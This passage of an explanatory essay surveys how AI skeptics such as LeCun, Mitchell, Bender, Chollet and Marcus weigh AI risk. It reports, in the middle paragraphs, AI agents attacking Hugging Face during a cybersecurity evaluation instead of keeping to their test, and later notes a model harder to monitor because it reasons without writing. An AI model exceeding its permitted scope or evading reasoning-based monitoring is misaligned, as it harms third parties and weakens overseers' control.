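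LeCun's general conclusion has not changed. In September 2026, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*). He prefers a design called JEPA, which is meant to build an internal picture of its surroundings and predict how they will change. Two weeks after the talk, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

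At an event in Seoul on October 12, LeCun said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, and that it is not smart enough to control humanity (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception for software weakens his case, because a system that is good at software could do a lot of damage through computers even if it understands the physical world poorly.

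In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports LeCun's view that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, in environments that people had failed to isolate properly. He may be right about the cause. But arguing that AI is safe when people isolate it properly is different from arguing that it is too limited to be dangerous, and the first argument depends on people not repeating that mistake.

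LeCun also has reasons for not fearing AI that don't depend on what models can do now. The French commentary *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* attributes to him the view that the urge to dominate comes from biology, not intelligence. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already made this argument in Scientific American in 2019, so he didn't adopt it in response to better models. In Seoul he added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule people. LeCun has therefore kept his priorities and main reasons, though he has narrowed what he says models cannot do.

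In a 2023 public debate, Mitchell and LeCun argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat. One of her reasons, which she had given in a 2019 New York Times essay, was that a truly superintelligent machine would have common sense and would not pursue a goal in an absurdly literal way. High test scores do not refute this, since she was describing what a very capable system would be like. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against it, because the agents were skilled enough to break into a real company but did not keep to the test they had been given.

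Bender's reason for giving extinction risk low priority does not depend on test scores either. In 2023, she and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because they thought it distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. Someone could accept that models reason very well and still think those harms should come first.

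Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more and more intelligent, was implausible. He thought intelligence depended on a system's surroundings and that progress would keep running into new bottlenecks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. It takes the possibility seriously enough to measure, but this doesn't show that Chollet now fears it.

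Marcus is the clearest example of someone who doubts AI's abilities and still worries about its dangers. In March 2023, he signed the letter that Bender criticized, and he wrote that serious risks from AI did not depend on AGI. The terms of his 2024 bet include a note that he worried about rapid progress without major progress on aligning AI with human values (Marcus and Brundage). Unreliability can itself make a system dangerous, especially if people trust it with important work.

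Astra added to his worries. He thought that without knowing how it worked, nobody could be confident about what it could do or what new risks it might bring, and he doubted that the world was ready. He was also concerned that it was harder to monitor than earlier models. Developers try to catch dangerous behavior partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and they have less to read when a model can do more without it. According to Latent Space, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could do tasks that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

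People who expect faster progress can also respond to it in opposite ways. Hofstadter became afraid, and Brundage, who expected very rapid progress, thought AI development should have "brakes". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu changed their minds about how soon AI might become very capable, and conceded their bet against short timelines in 2023. This did not persuade them to slow AI down, and in 2025 they helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.
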